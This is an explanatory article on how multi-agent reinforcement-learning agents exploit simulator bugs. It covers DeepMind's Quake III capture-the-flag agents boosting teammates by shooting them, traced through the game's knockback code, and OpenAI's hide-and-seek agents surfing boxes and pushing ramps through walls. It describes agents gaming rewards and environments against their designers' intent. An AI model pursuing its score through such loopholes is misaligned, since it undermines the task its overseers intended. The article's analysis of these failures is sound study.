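# Simulator bugs as unintended strategies in multi-agent game AI

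## How game agents are trained, and what counts as a simulator bug

Programs that learn to win video games sometimes win by using faults in the game's software. In *Quake III Arena*, a 1999 shooting game, programs that the AI company DeepMind had trained to play capture the flag learned that shooting a teammate in the back made the teammate move faster. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Is Learning Teamwork by Dominating in Multiplayer Video Games* reports that the programs used this to their advantage.

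An agent is a program that chooses actions in a game based on what it observes. The simulator is the software that determines what happens after each action. An exploit is a strategy that gains its advantage from simulator behavior the designers did not intend. Agents learn exploits through the same training that produces good play.

### Learning from reward

Most game agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a number called the reward measures how well the agent is doing. Agents play in episodes. In capture the flag, an episode is one five-minute match in which two teams try to take each other's flag while guarding their own. Players can also tag opponents to send them back to their starting points (DeepMind, 2019).

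An episode runs in small steps. At each step, every agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the simulator uses all the actions to work out the next state of the game and sends each agent a reward (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). In the Quake experiments reported in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), agents received the pixels of a first-person view and the points from the scoreboard, and acted through a simulated gamepad. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. In these experiments it was a neural network, and training adjusted the network's weights, its internal numbers, so that actions which had led to more reward became more likely.

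What training maximizes is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, writes this sum as

G<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>t+1</sub> + γR<sub>t+2</sub> + γ²R<sub>t+3</sub> + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. If γ is 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps later still counts for about 0.37 of a point, so a long walk to the enemy flag can pay. Maps, opponents and luck differ from match to match, and training therefore maximizes the average of the sum. The formula has no term for how the points came about. A policy that scores through a fault in the collision code and a policy that scores through teamwork differ, for the purposes of training, only in their totals.

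Winning alone makes a poor reward, because a match contains thousands of actions and only one result. Developers usually add smaller rewards for events during the match. Jaderberg and colleagues started from Quake's own points for events such as capturing a flag, and let the weight each agent gave those events change during training. These smaller rewards make learning possible, but they don't exactly match what the designers want.

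### Self-play and populations

An agent in a competitive game needs opponents, and in self-play it trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which one side's policy stays frozen while the other adapts to it, and then the two swap roles. The known weakness is that an agent fits itself to a single opponent and forgets how to beat older ones, so developers keep old versions in the pool of opponents. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, played 80 percent of its training games against its current self and 20 percent against its past selves, according to *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Some systems also favor harder past opponents, since an agent learns little from very weak ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that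 self-play can still settle on second-rate strategies. Pure self-play also includes no human games, so the agent never sees which moves people regard as normal.

Population-based training trains many agents at once. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) laid out a cycle in which each agent learns separately for a while, and then a weak agent can copy the weights of a stronger one. The program then randomly alters the copy's hyperparameters, which are settings of the learning process such as how large each adjustment to the network is. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) use a common version that ranks all the agents, replaces the bottom quarter with altered copies of the top quarter, and repeats. The Quake population had 30 agents that served as one another's teammates and opponents in matches between players of similar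 skill. Reinforcement learning trained each agent to maximize its weighted points, while selection across the population favored the weightings and settings that won matches.

Doulazmi and colleagues found that frequent ranking in this kind of selection favors quick gains over slower, better ones, and that repeated copying makes the population more alike. An agent that stumbles on something profitable also passes it on to its copies, even if that is an exploit. The method is still used well beyond games. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulation framework for robots, includes it, and *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to groups of eight language models. There, most of the improvement came from copying the better models, and random changes to the settings added little unless the starting settings were poor.

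### The parts of a simulator

A training simulator has four parts, and any of them can be wrong. The flaws in this table are invented, and they come from an imaginary game in which two teams have five minutes to carry crates to a dock and the team that delivers more wins.

| Part | What it does | Flaw | What an agent could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engine | Computes movement, collisions and damage | Two crates pushed into the same spot fly apart with great force | Stand on the crates and cross the map in a second |
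| Rules | Settle what players may do and who wins | The match ends, with the score as it stands, once a whole team has left the field | Deliver one crate, then walk off with the win |
| Wrapper | Passes observations, actions and rewards between the game and the training program | It accepts any number as a walking speed, though a gamepad cannot send more than 1 | Send 50 and outrun everybody |
| Reward | Gives training the number to maximize | To help beginners, every crate picked up earns a tenth of a point | Lift and drop one crate for five minutes |

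The wrapper is especially suspect because it exists only for training, so customers have not tested it through years of play. A person using a gamepad could not send a walking speed of 50, for example.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems, sorts such cases into two groups. In the first, the agent stays within the game as built, but the score rewards the wrong thing. The clearest example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also awards points for hitting targets along the course. An agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. In the second group, the reward may be sensible, but a glitch or a missing constraint in the environment lets the agent get around the challenge, as when agents in a game of hide-and-seek rode on top of boxes to get past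 their opponents' walls. The crate-lifting flaw in the table belongs to the first group, and the other three belong to the second. The distinction helps in choosing a repair, since a bad reward calls for a change in what the agent earns points for, while a bad environment calls for a bug fix or an explicit limit.

Dharna and colleagues nevertheless call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the constraints of the environment jointly define the task. For the team that walks off the field, the developers could change the rule so that play continues, or keep the rule and subtract points for leaving. The first repair treats the behavior as an environment flaw, while the second treats the same behavior as a reward flaw. Dharna and colleagues accept this consequence, and say that a different repair would have put one StarCraft II exploit in the other group. The boat race is also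 hard to classify. They think the same score would probably not have taught the agent to go in circles on a course without a lagoon.

### Strafe jumping, a bug that became a skill

Software always does what its code determines, so a line of code is a bug only relative to the intended task, which is the game as its designers meant people to play it, including limits they never wrote down. That standard can change even when the code doesn't. Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin trace one such case through the source code of the Quake games in *What is Strafe Jumping?*.

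Strafe jumping lets a player reach up to twice the normal running speed by jumping repeatedly while steering at particular angles with the keys and mouse. Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin trace it mainly to one short function, which adds speed when the player presses a direction key. The function has a speed limit but applies it only to the player's speed in the direction of the key press. Suppose the limit is 100 and the player is already moving north at 100. Pushing north adds nothing. If the player pushes 60 degrees to one side, only half of the existing speed, 50, lies in that direction, so the function can add up to 50 more. If it adds 5 in one frame, the player's total speed rises to about 102.6, which is over the limit, and the next frame can add more. Friction with the ground would normally remove the excess, but the player avoids it by jumping again at the moment of landing.

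John Carmack, the lead programmer at id Software, which made Quake, wrote in his public work notes in June 1999 that strafe jumping was "an exploitable bug", and that the hard practice players had put into it did not justify keeping it. He had written a fix, which remains in the published code, disabled, beside a comment that calls it the "proper way" but says it "feels bad", because it also spoiled ordinary running. Many players defended the jump. By the time *Quake III Arena* came out, id's level designers were building for it. On one official map, a jump from a bridge takes a player to the railgun, a very powerful weapon, in just under three seconds, instead of the 10 to 15 the ordinary route takes. *Quake Live*, the 2010 browser version, has official tutorials in the technique.

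The function behind strafe jumping is the same in *Quake III Arena* as in *Quake II* (1997), but what the designers wanted had changed. An agent that learned to strafe jump would have been using an exploit by Carmack's standard of June 1999, but a basic skill by the standard of *Quake Live*.

Some cases fall in between. In rocket jumping, another Quake technique, players use the blast of their own rocket to throw themselves into the air. Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin distinguish it from strafe jumping because it combines deliberately written rules in a way nobody had expected, while strafe jumping doesn't follow from any written rule. Whether a rocket jump is an exploit depends on whether the designers meant to allow everything their rules make possible or only the uses they had in mind, and often they have never had to decide.

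### Tactics, exploits and training failures

Strange play is weak evidence of an exploit. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game so shocked Go players that some thought the human operator had made a mistake. The move was a shoulder hit, which players learn to make on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. In a recollection reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver of DeepMind says that the move helped win the game and that players now think it reasonable. It was a surprising but legal tactic, because it broke a convention but no rule and would have worked just as well on a wooden board.

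An agent may also behave oddly, such as by spinning in a corner, because its training went wrong, and it gains nothing from this behavior. Bista's catalog of such failures includes observations with wrongly scaled values, rewards so rare that the agent never finds one, and training code that keeps counting expected reward after an episode has ended, which gives the agent false estimates of the value of its actions.

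The reward usually distinguishes a failure from the other two. The boat in CoastRunners caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course. It would have looked broken to anyone watching, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. A low score is less conclusive, because an agent can be stuck with a mediocre exploit that scores higher than anything else it has tried but lower than competent play. A fair test compares the agent's score with the score it gets when it cannot use the exploit.

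Tactics and exploits both raise an agent's score, so telling them apart requires finding which part of the simulator produces the gain and whether the designers intended that part to behave as it does. The answer is clear for placing a stone in Go, but for a jump in Quake it varied over the years and among people at id Software.

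## Quake III Capture the Flag: shooting a teammate to make him faster

DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents played on the engine that produced strafe jumping. DeepMind released its first results in July 2018 and published the work in *Science* in May 2019. The work attracted attention because programs that had learned separately could play as a team, with each other and with people, in a fast three-dimensional game. Shooting a teammate in the back is a minor and poorly documented part of the experiment, but the engine's public source code shows how such a shot could speed the teammate up.

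### The game and the training

A team scores when one of its players touches the flag in the opposing base, carries it home and runs into the team's own flag, which must be in its place. Players tag opponents by hitting them with a disc from a gadget they carry. A tagged flag carrier drops the flag. A teammate can then pick it up, but if a player from the team that owns it touches it first, it returns to base at once. Carriers have good reason to hurry because opponents can tag them anywhere along the way and the match lasts only five minutes.

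Jaderberg and colleagues varied the maps so that the agents wouldn't get used to one. For each indoor match, a program generated a new flat maze of rooms and corridors. Outdoor matches used a stock of 1,000 hilly landscapes with rocks and cacti, and the researchers held back ten of these landscapes for testing. They also anticipated at least one unintended shortcut. An agent could have used the picture of the sky to find its way, so they rotated each indoor map at random.

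An agent received an 84-by-84-pixel image fifteen times a second and responded to each one with one of 540 combinations of turning, looking up or down, walking, sidestepping, jumping and firing. It made 4,500 of these decisions in a match. The agents could communicate with each other only through their actions in the game.

Rewards came from 13 kinds of event. In Quake's points system, a capture earns 6 points for the player who makes it and 5 for a teammate. Picking up the enemy flag or returning your team's flag earns 1 point. Tagging an opponent earns 1, or 2 if the opponent is carrying the flag. The other seven events, such as a capture by the opposing team, earn no points. The agents in the main experiment started with random weights instead, positive for good events and negative for bad ones. Early on, the agents put a large weight on picking up the enemy flag. Later this weight fell,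 while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled.

Hitting a teammate is not among the 13 events, so a shot into a teammate's back brought no reward or penalty in itself. It could be rewarded only through what happened afterwards.

Each training match had two players a side. When a weak agent copied a stronger one, it took the stronger agent's network, settings and reward weights. Each copied setting or reward weight then had a 5 percent chance of changing, usually by 20 percent up or down, and the training program waited 1,000 matches before changing anything again. Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. Agents that trained by self-play on Quake's fixed points improved, but their skill leveled off below that of strong human players.

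DeepMind's full system, For The Win (FTW), did better. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) plots its skill passing that of average human players after about 100,000 matches and that of strong ones after about 180,000. Training continued to about 450,000 matches, which PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* compares to four years of play.

### Results against people

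Forty people with experience of first-person games played in the main test. The researchers mixed them with agents at random, as teammates and as opponents, and didn't tell them which players were agents. On average, a pair of humans captured 16 fewer flags per match than a pair of FTW agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and these mixed teams won about 5 percent of the time. In a survey, the participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

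Two professional game testers then tried to find weaknesses in the agents. After twelve hours of practice on maps that changed every match, they won 25 percent of their matches and drew about 6 percent. But on a single complicated map that stayed the same, they could win consistently within six hours by mapping the agents' preferred routes and coordinating their own runs to avoid them. IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind gets software agents to work together* notes that this result appeared in a supplementary document for the press, not in the *Science* paper.

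Quick reflexes explain part of the agents' success. The agents fired at a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and hit with 80 percent of their attempts, while people hit with 48 percent. To test how much reaction speed mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21 percent of their matches against these slower agents, and the professional testers won 30 percent.

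PBS reports that Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech who took no part in the work, doubted that this was collaboration in the human sense, because each agent responds on its own to what it sees, while human players can talk to one another. The speed boost doesn't require that kind of collaboration, since one agent can push another without any agreement between them.

### The evidence for the speed boost

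The public evidence for the exploit is thin. Smithsonian magazine describes it as a bug in a single sentence, without naming a source. Other parts of the article draw on a report by Edd Gent in *Science*, including a quotation from Max Jaderberg, the project's lead author, on the high-level behaviors that emerged in training. The claim about the boost may come from the same report. It is also unclear which agents sped up, because the article's wording is that shooting a teammate "gave them a speed boost", and "them" could refer to the agents that fired or the ones that were hit.

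The 2018 paper and its long supplement don't mention the boost, although they cover the maps, rewards, network and typical behavior in detail. DeepMind's 2019 article doesn't mention it either, and nor do the reports that IEEE Spectrum and PBS published on the day the *Science* paper came out. Silence in a news story means little, since a reporter has room for only a few details. The gap in DeepMind's own accounts matters more, because it leaves basic questions unanswered:

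- how many of the 30 agents learned the trick, and when in training they did;
- how often they used it, and whether mainly on flag carriers;
- how much speed a shot added;
- whether the developers changed anything after they noticed.

Jaderberg and colleagues ran an automatic analysis of the agents' behavior, but it was not set up to find boosting. They cut recorded matches into two-second clips, described each step of a clip by 56 yes-or-no features, and had a program sort the clips into 32 groups. The features include how close the other players are, which room the agent is in, who has which flag and whether the agent has just tagged an opponent. None records hits on teammates or players' speed. A boost would have appeared in this data as two teammates near each other, with one perhaps moving away unusually fast.

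One of the groups of behavior that Jaderberg and colleagues found was following a teammate, which became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. They attribute the decline to the agents learning to divide up the work. An agent that follows a runner is in the right place to shoot the runner in the back, so the following and the shooting may be connected, but the researchers don't report what the followers were shooting at.

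The agents probably had the information they needed to choose a good moment to shoot a teammate. The researchers found single neurons that responded to particular facts about the match, including one that was active only while the agent's teammate held the flag. An agent could in principle use that signal to shoot its teammate only when he was carrying the flag. Distance would have been a limit, because only 0.5 percent of the agents' tags were at long range, compared with 17 percent for people, perhaps because the agents saw a much coarser picture.

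Two of the published tests give some idea of how much the boost could have mattered, although neither was designed to measure it. The first is a version of the game without opponents, which Jaderberg and colleagues call fetch, in which two agents collect as many flags as they can. Each agent can hit only its partner, so a count of hits would have measured the exploit almost directly. Teams of FTW agents scored 37 flags per match. A version of the agent without the part of its network that works on a slower timescale scored 23, and the scripted bots that come with Quake scored 14. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of agent to better coordination in moving around the maze. They report where the agents went but not how often they shot, so pushing may or may not have contributed to the lead.

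In the other test, the researchers discarded a share of the agents' tags in matches against scripted bots of medium skill. As the agents' accuracy fell from 80 percent to 40, their chance of winning fell from about 100 percent to 90. If the discarded shots included those at teammates, the agents also lost about half of their boosts, so they probably didn't depend on the exploit, at least against medium-skill bots. A direct test would have compared the same agents with and without the push, but neither of DeepMind's accounts includes one.

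### What a hit does in the Quake code

DeepMind Lab, the research platform on which the agents trained, is a modified version of *Quake III Arena*. DeepMind built it from ioquake3, a version of the game's published code that volunteers maintain. Debian's *g_combat.c*, a file that comes with the Debian operating system's copy of ioquake3, contains the function that runs whenever something hits a player. For a shot from a weapon, its main steps are these:

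1. It sets a number called knockback equal to the damage of the hit, up to a maximum of 200.
2. It uses this number to calculate a push in the direction of the shot, and adds the push to the target's velocity.
3. It starts a short timer, unless one is already running. According to the developers' comment, the timer is there so that the player who was hit "can't cancel out the movement immediately".
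4. It checks whether the shooter and the target are on the same team. If they are, and friendly fire is off, the function stops here.
5. Otherwise it goes on to update the shooter's count of hits and to take armor and health from the target.

The friendly fire setting decides whether players can hurt their own side. When it is off, a shot at a teammate does no damage but still pushes him and speeds him up, because the function applies the push before it checks whether the two players are on the same side.

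The early stop also removes the penalties that might discourage such a shot. When friendly fire is on, hitting a teammate lowers the shooter's hit count, and a shooter who kills a teammate loses a point. When friendly fire is off, the function stops before the line that lowers the count, and the shot can't kill.

If this function is the cause, the code also resolves the ambiguity in the Smithsonian sentence. The runner gets the boost, because the function changes the velocity of the player who is hit, not the shooter.

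### How large the push is

The push in step 2 follows a simple formula:

velocity added = knockback setting × damage / 200

The 200 is the mass that the function gives every player, and the other two numbers are set elsewhere in the game. In standard Quake, they are usually a knockback setting of 1000 and 100 points of damage for a hit from the railgun, which Jaderberg and colleagues describe as equivalent to their disc gadget. The push is then 1000 × 100 / 200 = 500 units per second. A player normally runs at about 320 units per second, so a hit from directly behind raises the runner's speed to about 820, more than two and a half times normal.

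A shot's effect depends on the direction of its push as well as the size. The table gives the resulting speeds, in units per second, for a player running straight toward home at 320. A minus sign means the player is moving away from home.

| Where the shot comes from | Total speed after the hit | Speed toward home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly behind | 820 | 820 |
| Behind, 30 degrees to one side | 793 | 753 |
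| Directly from the side | 594 | 320 |
| Directly in front | 180 | −180 |

A shot from the side increases the runner's speed but doesn't get the runner home any sooner, and will probably send the runner into a wall. A shot from the front throws the runner backward. This fits the one detail Smithsonian gives about the technique, that the agents shot their teammates in the back. A shot 30 degrees off from directly behind still provides most of the benefit.

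The timer lasts two milliseconds for each point of knockback, with a minimum of 50 milliseconds and a maximum of 200. A railgun hit gives the full 200. If the runner keeps the whole push for that time, he gains 500 × 0.2 = 100 units of distance, which would otherwise take about 0.3 seconds to run. Ground friction then reduces the extra speed, though more slowly if the runner jumps. The function doesn't limit the target's total speed, so a second hit from behind would add another 500 units per second.

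The third of a second saved on each trip is about five of the agent's steps. The discount factor in this experiment was 0.99 per step, so a capture that comes five steps sooner is worth about 5 percent more in training. The time saved also leaves more of the five-minute match for further captures. The shooter could benefit too, since a teammate's capture was one of the rewarded events.

Agents could also easily have come across the push by accident. Firing is a yes-or-no choice, so half of the 540 action combinations include a shot. An agent that picks combinations at random, as these roughly did at the start, fires often and in many directions, and will sometimes hit its partner. If friendly fire was off, those hits would not have taught it to stop.

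### From the Quake code to DeepMind's agents

The link between this function and the agents' behavior is an inference. DeepMind said in its 2018 paper and its 2019 article that it changed Quake's look but kept its game mechanics. If those mechanics include the damage function, a shot from behind would have produced the kind of boost Smithsonian describes. The function explains both the extra speed and the shot in the back without further assumptions, which is reasonably good evidence that it was the cause.

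The push in DeepMind's version may have been different. DeepMind notes that its copy of ioquake3 contains "extensive modifications and additions", any of which could affect hits, and it may not have started from the same version as the Debian file. Calling the disc gadget equivalent to the railgun suggests equal damage but doesn't confirm it, and the knockback setting could also have been different. The push is proportional to both damage and the knockback setting, so with half the damage, for instance, the runner would gain 250 units per second instead of 500.

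A bigger uncertainty is whether friendly fire was on, which neither DeepMind account specifies. It was probably off, because the rules in the 2018 paper mention tagging only opponents and the list of rewarded events has no entry for tagging a teammate. If it was on, each shot would have pushed the runner just as hard but also hurt him. The agents might still have used the push occasionally, when a carrier was close to home and could survive the damage, but they would have had much less reason to use it regularly.

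### Whether it was a bug

Smithsonian calls the boost a bug, but much of the code suggests that the programmers wanted hits to work this way. Next to the lines that calculate the push, they wrote that the function should add momentum "even if the damage won't be taken". In the same function, they deliberately calculated the knockback before halving the damage players do to themselves, "so rocket jumping works". They also noted that a player wearing the battle suit, an item that protects against explosions, still "takes knockback".

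It is less clear that the programmers had teammates in mind. None of these comments mentions teammates, and the one on the friendly-fire check is only about damage. The comment on the timer assumes that the player who gets hit will try to resist the push, whereas the runner in the capture-the-flag exploit wants it. The function can also switch the push off for particular targets or particular kinds of hit, but the programmers used neither option for teammates. They may have liked the idea of teammates pushing each other, or it may never have come up, but the file doesn't contain enough to tell.

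This boost looks more like rocket jumping than strafe jumping under the distinction that Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin draw. It comes from combining two rules that each work as intended: a hit pushes its target, and teammates can't hurt each other.

DeepMind's intentions don't settle whether the boost should count as an unintended strategy. It wanted to find out whether agents could play a real game at a human level, so it kept the mechanics unchanged. On this view, the boost is simply part of Quake. The human players in the tournament could also have pushed each other this way with a gamepad. But DeepMind described tagging as a way to send opponents back to base, and shooting one's own flag carrier is an odd use of it. People studying teamwork could reasonably see the trick as either a distraction or a good example of teamwork.

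One small change, moving the same-team check from step 4 to before step 2, would stop teammates from pushing each other. Rocket jumping would still work, because the check ignores players who hit themselves. Turning on friendly fire would be a milder remedy that keeps the push but causes the runner to lose health. Either change would have made DeepMind's game slightly different from the Quake that people play, and DeepMind doesn't report making either in its two accounts.

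## Hide-and-seek: running away, removing ramps and riding boxes

OpenAI built its own game for a hide-and-seek experiment published in September 2019. Unlike the commercial game DeepMind used for its capture-the-flag agents, which people had been playing for almost twenty years, it had no history of human players finding its faults. OpenAI's agents found at least four ways to take advantage of flaws in the physics or of limits the designers had left out. The evidence is better than for the Quake speed boost because the researchers described all four themselves, though some only in a video caption.

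*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) tested whether competition between two teams would lead agents to use tools without any explicit reward for doing so. It did, and one of the exploits became part of the main result.

### The game and its rules

Two teams of one to three agents play hide-and-seek. The hiders try to stay out of the seekers' sight, and the seekers try to keep the hiders in view. The field has two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated. The simulator also places fixed walls and rooms at random.

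An agent's body is a simple sphere. It has three kinds of action, which it can combine:

- It can move by applying a force to itself, or turn by applying a twisting force.
- It can grab the nearest object, which stays bound to it until it lets go.
- It can lock an object in place, after which only its own team can unlock it.

An agent could grab or lock only what was close by and in front of it. The agents received the positions and speeds of objects and other players directly, whereas the Quake agents worked from pixels. Each agent got this information only for objects and players in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone.

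A match lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. After that, each hider gets +1 when the whole team is hidden and −1 when a seeker can see any hider, and the seekers get the opposite. If the simulator gives this reward at each of the remaining 144 steps, as the description implies, a hider's total lies between −144 and +144 before any penalties. Agents get no direct reward for moving a box or climbing a ramp.

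MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics researchers use, computes the movement and collisions.

### Six stages of play

The hiders and seekers all used the same policy and learned by self-play, without the evolving population of the Quake experiments. Their play went through six stages.

| Stage | What changes | Matches played by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
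| Shelters | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | 100 million |
| Ramp defense | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the field and lock them there | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| Surf defense | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million |

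Baker and colleagues give the figures for the first five stages, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the last. All are approximate. In a separate test of training speed, for instance, Baker and colleagues' standard model took 132.3 million matches and 34 hours to reach ramp defense. At that rate, box surfing would have appeared after about four days. This fits *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, in which lead researcher Bowen Baker told Benson that training took less than five days, with about 4,000 matches running in parallel.

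The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last because the hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only tool against a shelter.

### Running away behind a box

In early versions of the game, the field had no edge. Dharna and colleagues describe how the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and then ran backward forever, keeping the wall between themselves and the seekers. This worked because the rules define hiding only by line of sight, a grabbed object moves with the agent holding it, and an endless field has no corners where a hider could be trapped.

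Accounts differ on whether the hiders carried boxes or pieces of wall. Baker and colleagues mention boxes, as does OpenAI's video caption, which Packt Hub reproduced. Boxes are more likely, at least in the published game, where agents can't move walls. An elongated box looks much like a piece of wall, which may explain the difference, although early versions could also have had movable walls.

The exploit's frequency is also unclear. According to the caption, hiders learned it "in rare cases", while Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way. Both can be true if hiders discovered the strategy in few training runs but seekers could not counter it in those runs.

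The developers responded with walls around the field and a penalty for leaving it. Baker and colleagues put the penalty at −10 for an agent that goes outside an 18-meter square. They don't specify whether it applies once or at every step outside, but only a per-step penalty would be a reliable deterrent. A hider that is always hidden scores 288 points more than one that is always in view, so a single 10-point penalty would be small compared with what a perfect escape could gain. A 10-point penalty at every step would outweigh the 1 point per step that hiding earns.

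Dharna and colleagues suggest that the penalty was a backup in case agents got past the walls. But Baker and colleagues randomly varied the outer walls as well as the inner ones, including whether they were present, so in some matches the penalty was probably the only thing that kept agents on the field.

Neither measure stops a hider from carrying a box around inside the field. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and had one hider face one seeker, the hider still ran around using boxes as movable shields, and play didn't get past the second stage. With random walls, the same one-against-one game went through all six stages. Walls make a fixed shelter easier to build because they can serve as some of its sides, which probably made building more attractive than running. The layout therefore seems to have helped suppress the exploit.

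### Pushing ramps out through the walls

Once seekers can use ramps to climb into shelters, hiders have a strong reason to keep the ramps away from them. The intended strategies were to lock the ramps or bring them inside the shelter, but some hiders removed them from the field. Dharna and colleagues explain that a hider pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle until it went through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Benson also reports that the agents needed particular angles.

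A simulated wall is only a shape with a position, and the engine has to recalculate its solidity at every step. Quanta Magazine describes the simulator as preventing impossibilities such as agents walking through walls, but MuJoCo's method deliberately lets bodies in contact overlap slightly while a force pushes them apart. MuJoCo's documentation notes that all real materials give way a little, and that engineers often make the contact surfaces of robots soft on purpose.

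Such a contact behaves roughly like a spring, although the documentation describes simple spring models as unstable. The further an object sinks into a wall, the harder the wall pushes back. When an agent pushes an object against the wall, the object sinks in until the two forces balance, so a harder push produces a deeper overlap.

When an object sinks deep into a wall, the physics engine can push it out the wrong side. Suppose a wall is 10 centimeters thick, and the engine moves any buried corner of an object toward the nearest face of the wall. A corner that has sunk 3 centimeters goes back the way it came. At 7 centimeters, the far face is nearer, so the engine pushes the corner out through the other side.

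*Contact and Collision*, the manual for another physics simulator, ArtiSynth, warns of this problem and a related one with speed. ArtiSynth checks for overlaps only at fixed moments and ignores how fast objects are moving. If it checks 100 times a second, a thin plate moving at 10 meters per second travels 10 centimeters between checks. The plate can be in front of a 5-centimeter wall at one check and behind it at the next, without the simulator detecting a collision.

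A ramp is bulky and an agent pushes it fairly slowly, so deep overlap is the more likely explanation for the hiders' trick. It would also explain why the corner and the angle matter. In a corner, two walls push on the ramp in different directions, and the force from one may drive it deeper into the other. At some angles, only an edge or a point of the ramp touches the wall, which changes where the engine applies its forces. This explanation is a reconstruction, because OpenAI's caption attributes the exploit to MuJoCo's contact physics but doesn't specify which part of the calculation failed.

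The clearest countermeasure is a penalty in the quadrant environment, a simpler version of the game by Baker and colleagues, where agents lose points if they take an object outside the field. The environment has a fixed room in one corner, two boxes and one ramp. *AutoDIME* (2022) used a slightly modified version to test ways of choosing training situations automatically. It sets the penalty at −10, the same as for an agent that leaves the field. The penalty removes the incentive to push a ramp through the walls, although it doesn't make the walls more solid.

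Hiders in the quadrant environment had a particular reason to try pushing the ramp out, because they couldn't lock it. With the penalty in place, they learned to pull the ramp into the room before blocking the doors with boxes. For the main game, Baker and colleagues mention a penalty for agents that leave but none for objects, and they don't explain how they kept the ramps in. Hiders in that game could lock a ramp at the edge of the field, which was probably easier than finding the right angle to push it out.

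### Launching off ramps

Seekers also learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to a caption that Packt Hub reproduces. The designers hadn't planned this use of ramps.

Some upward motion is normal, since a ramp turns forward speed into height, but the effect is small at running speed. An agent that leaves the top of a 30-degree slope at 3 meters per second has an upward speed of 1.5 meters per second, which lifts it about 11 centimeters. If the launches were much higher than this, something else must have added energy.

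Soft contacts could have launched the agent upward. An agent that runs into the narrow gap between a ramp and a wall can overlap with both at once. The wall pushes it back toward the ramp, and the ramp's slope pushes it partly upward, so it shoots out of the gap. The agent can also deepen the overlap by continuing to push itself into the gap. OpenAI didn't publish an explanation, and the launch may instead have been an ordinary ramp jump at a higher speed.

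Neither the paper nor the caption mentions a fix. The hiders' ramp defense would have limited the bug's effect, because a ramp locked at the far edge of the field can throw a seeker over a nearby wall but not into a distant shelter. Seekers could still use the locked ramps for another purpose.

### Riding boxes

By 110 million matches, the hiders were locking both ramps at the edge of the field. Some 270 million matches later, the seekers found a way around this:

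1. A seeker drags an unlocked box to one of the locked ramps.
2. It climbs the ramp and jumps onto the box, which is too high to climb without one.
3. It grabs the box it is standing on.
4. It moves toward the shelter, and the box slides along underneath it.
5. At the shelter, it jumps in.

Quanta Magazine notes that the ride also lets a seeker look over walls. A seeker scores as soon as it can see a hider, so it doesn't have to get inside first.

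A person couldn't ride a box this way. People walk by pushing backward on the ground, which pushes them forward with equal force. Someone who tries to walk on top of a box pushes the box backward. If they hold on to the box to bring it along, their hands pull it forward as hard as their feet push it back, and the two forces cancel. To move themselves and the box together, they need to push against something else, such as the ground with a pole.

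The agents in OpenAI's game have no feet. Their movement action applies a force directly to their own bodies, and nothing receives the opposite push. On the ground this shortcut does no harm, because the ground wouldn't have moved anyway. But Baker and colleagues didn't make the force depend on touching the ground, so it also works on top of a box. When the agent is holding the box, the force moves both of them:

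acceleration = (F − friction) / (mass of agent + mass of box)

F is the force the agent applies to itself, and friction is the ground's resistance to the sliding box. If, to use invented values, F is 100 newtons, friction is 40 newtons and the box and rider have a combined mass of 20 kilograms, they speed up by 3 meters per second every second. For a real person, F would be zero because the forces between the rider and the box cancel, so the box would not move.

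The fault behind box surfing lies in how the game uses the physics engine, MuJoCo, though Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the simulator. MuJoCo correctly moves a body when the game applies a force to it, but the game allowed that force where no real agent could produce it. In ramp removal, by contrast, the engine's own contact calculation seems to have failed.

The seekers probably took so long to discover surfing because its steps are useless on their own. Dragging a box to the edge of the field moves it away from the hiders, and grabbing a box while standing on it does nothing until the agent also tries to move. Training could reinforce the sequence only after a seeker happened to complete most of it and saw a hider.

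### The hiders' answer to box surfing

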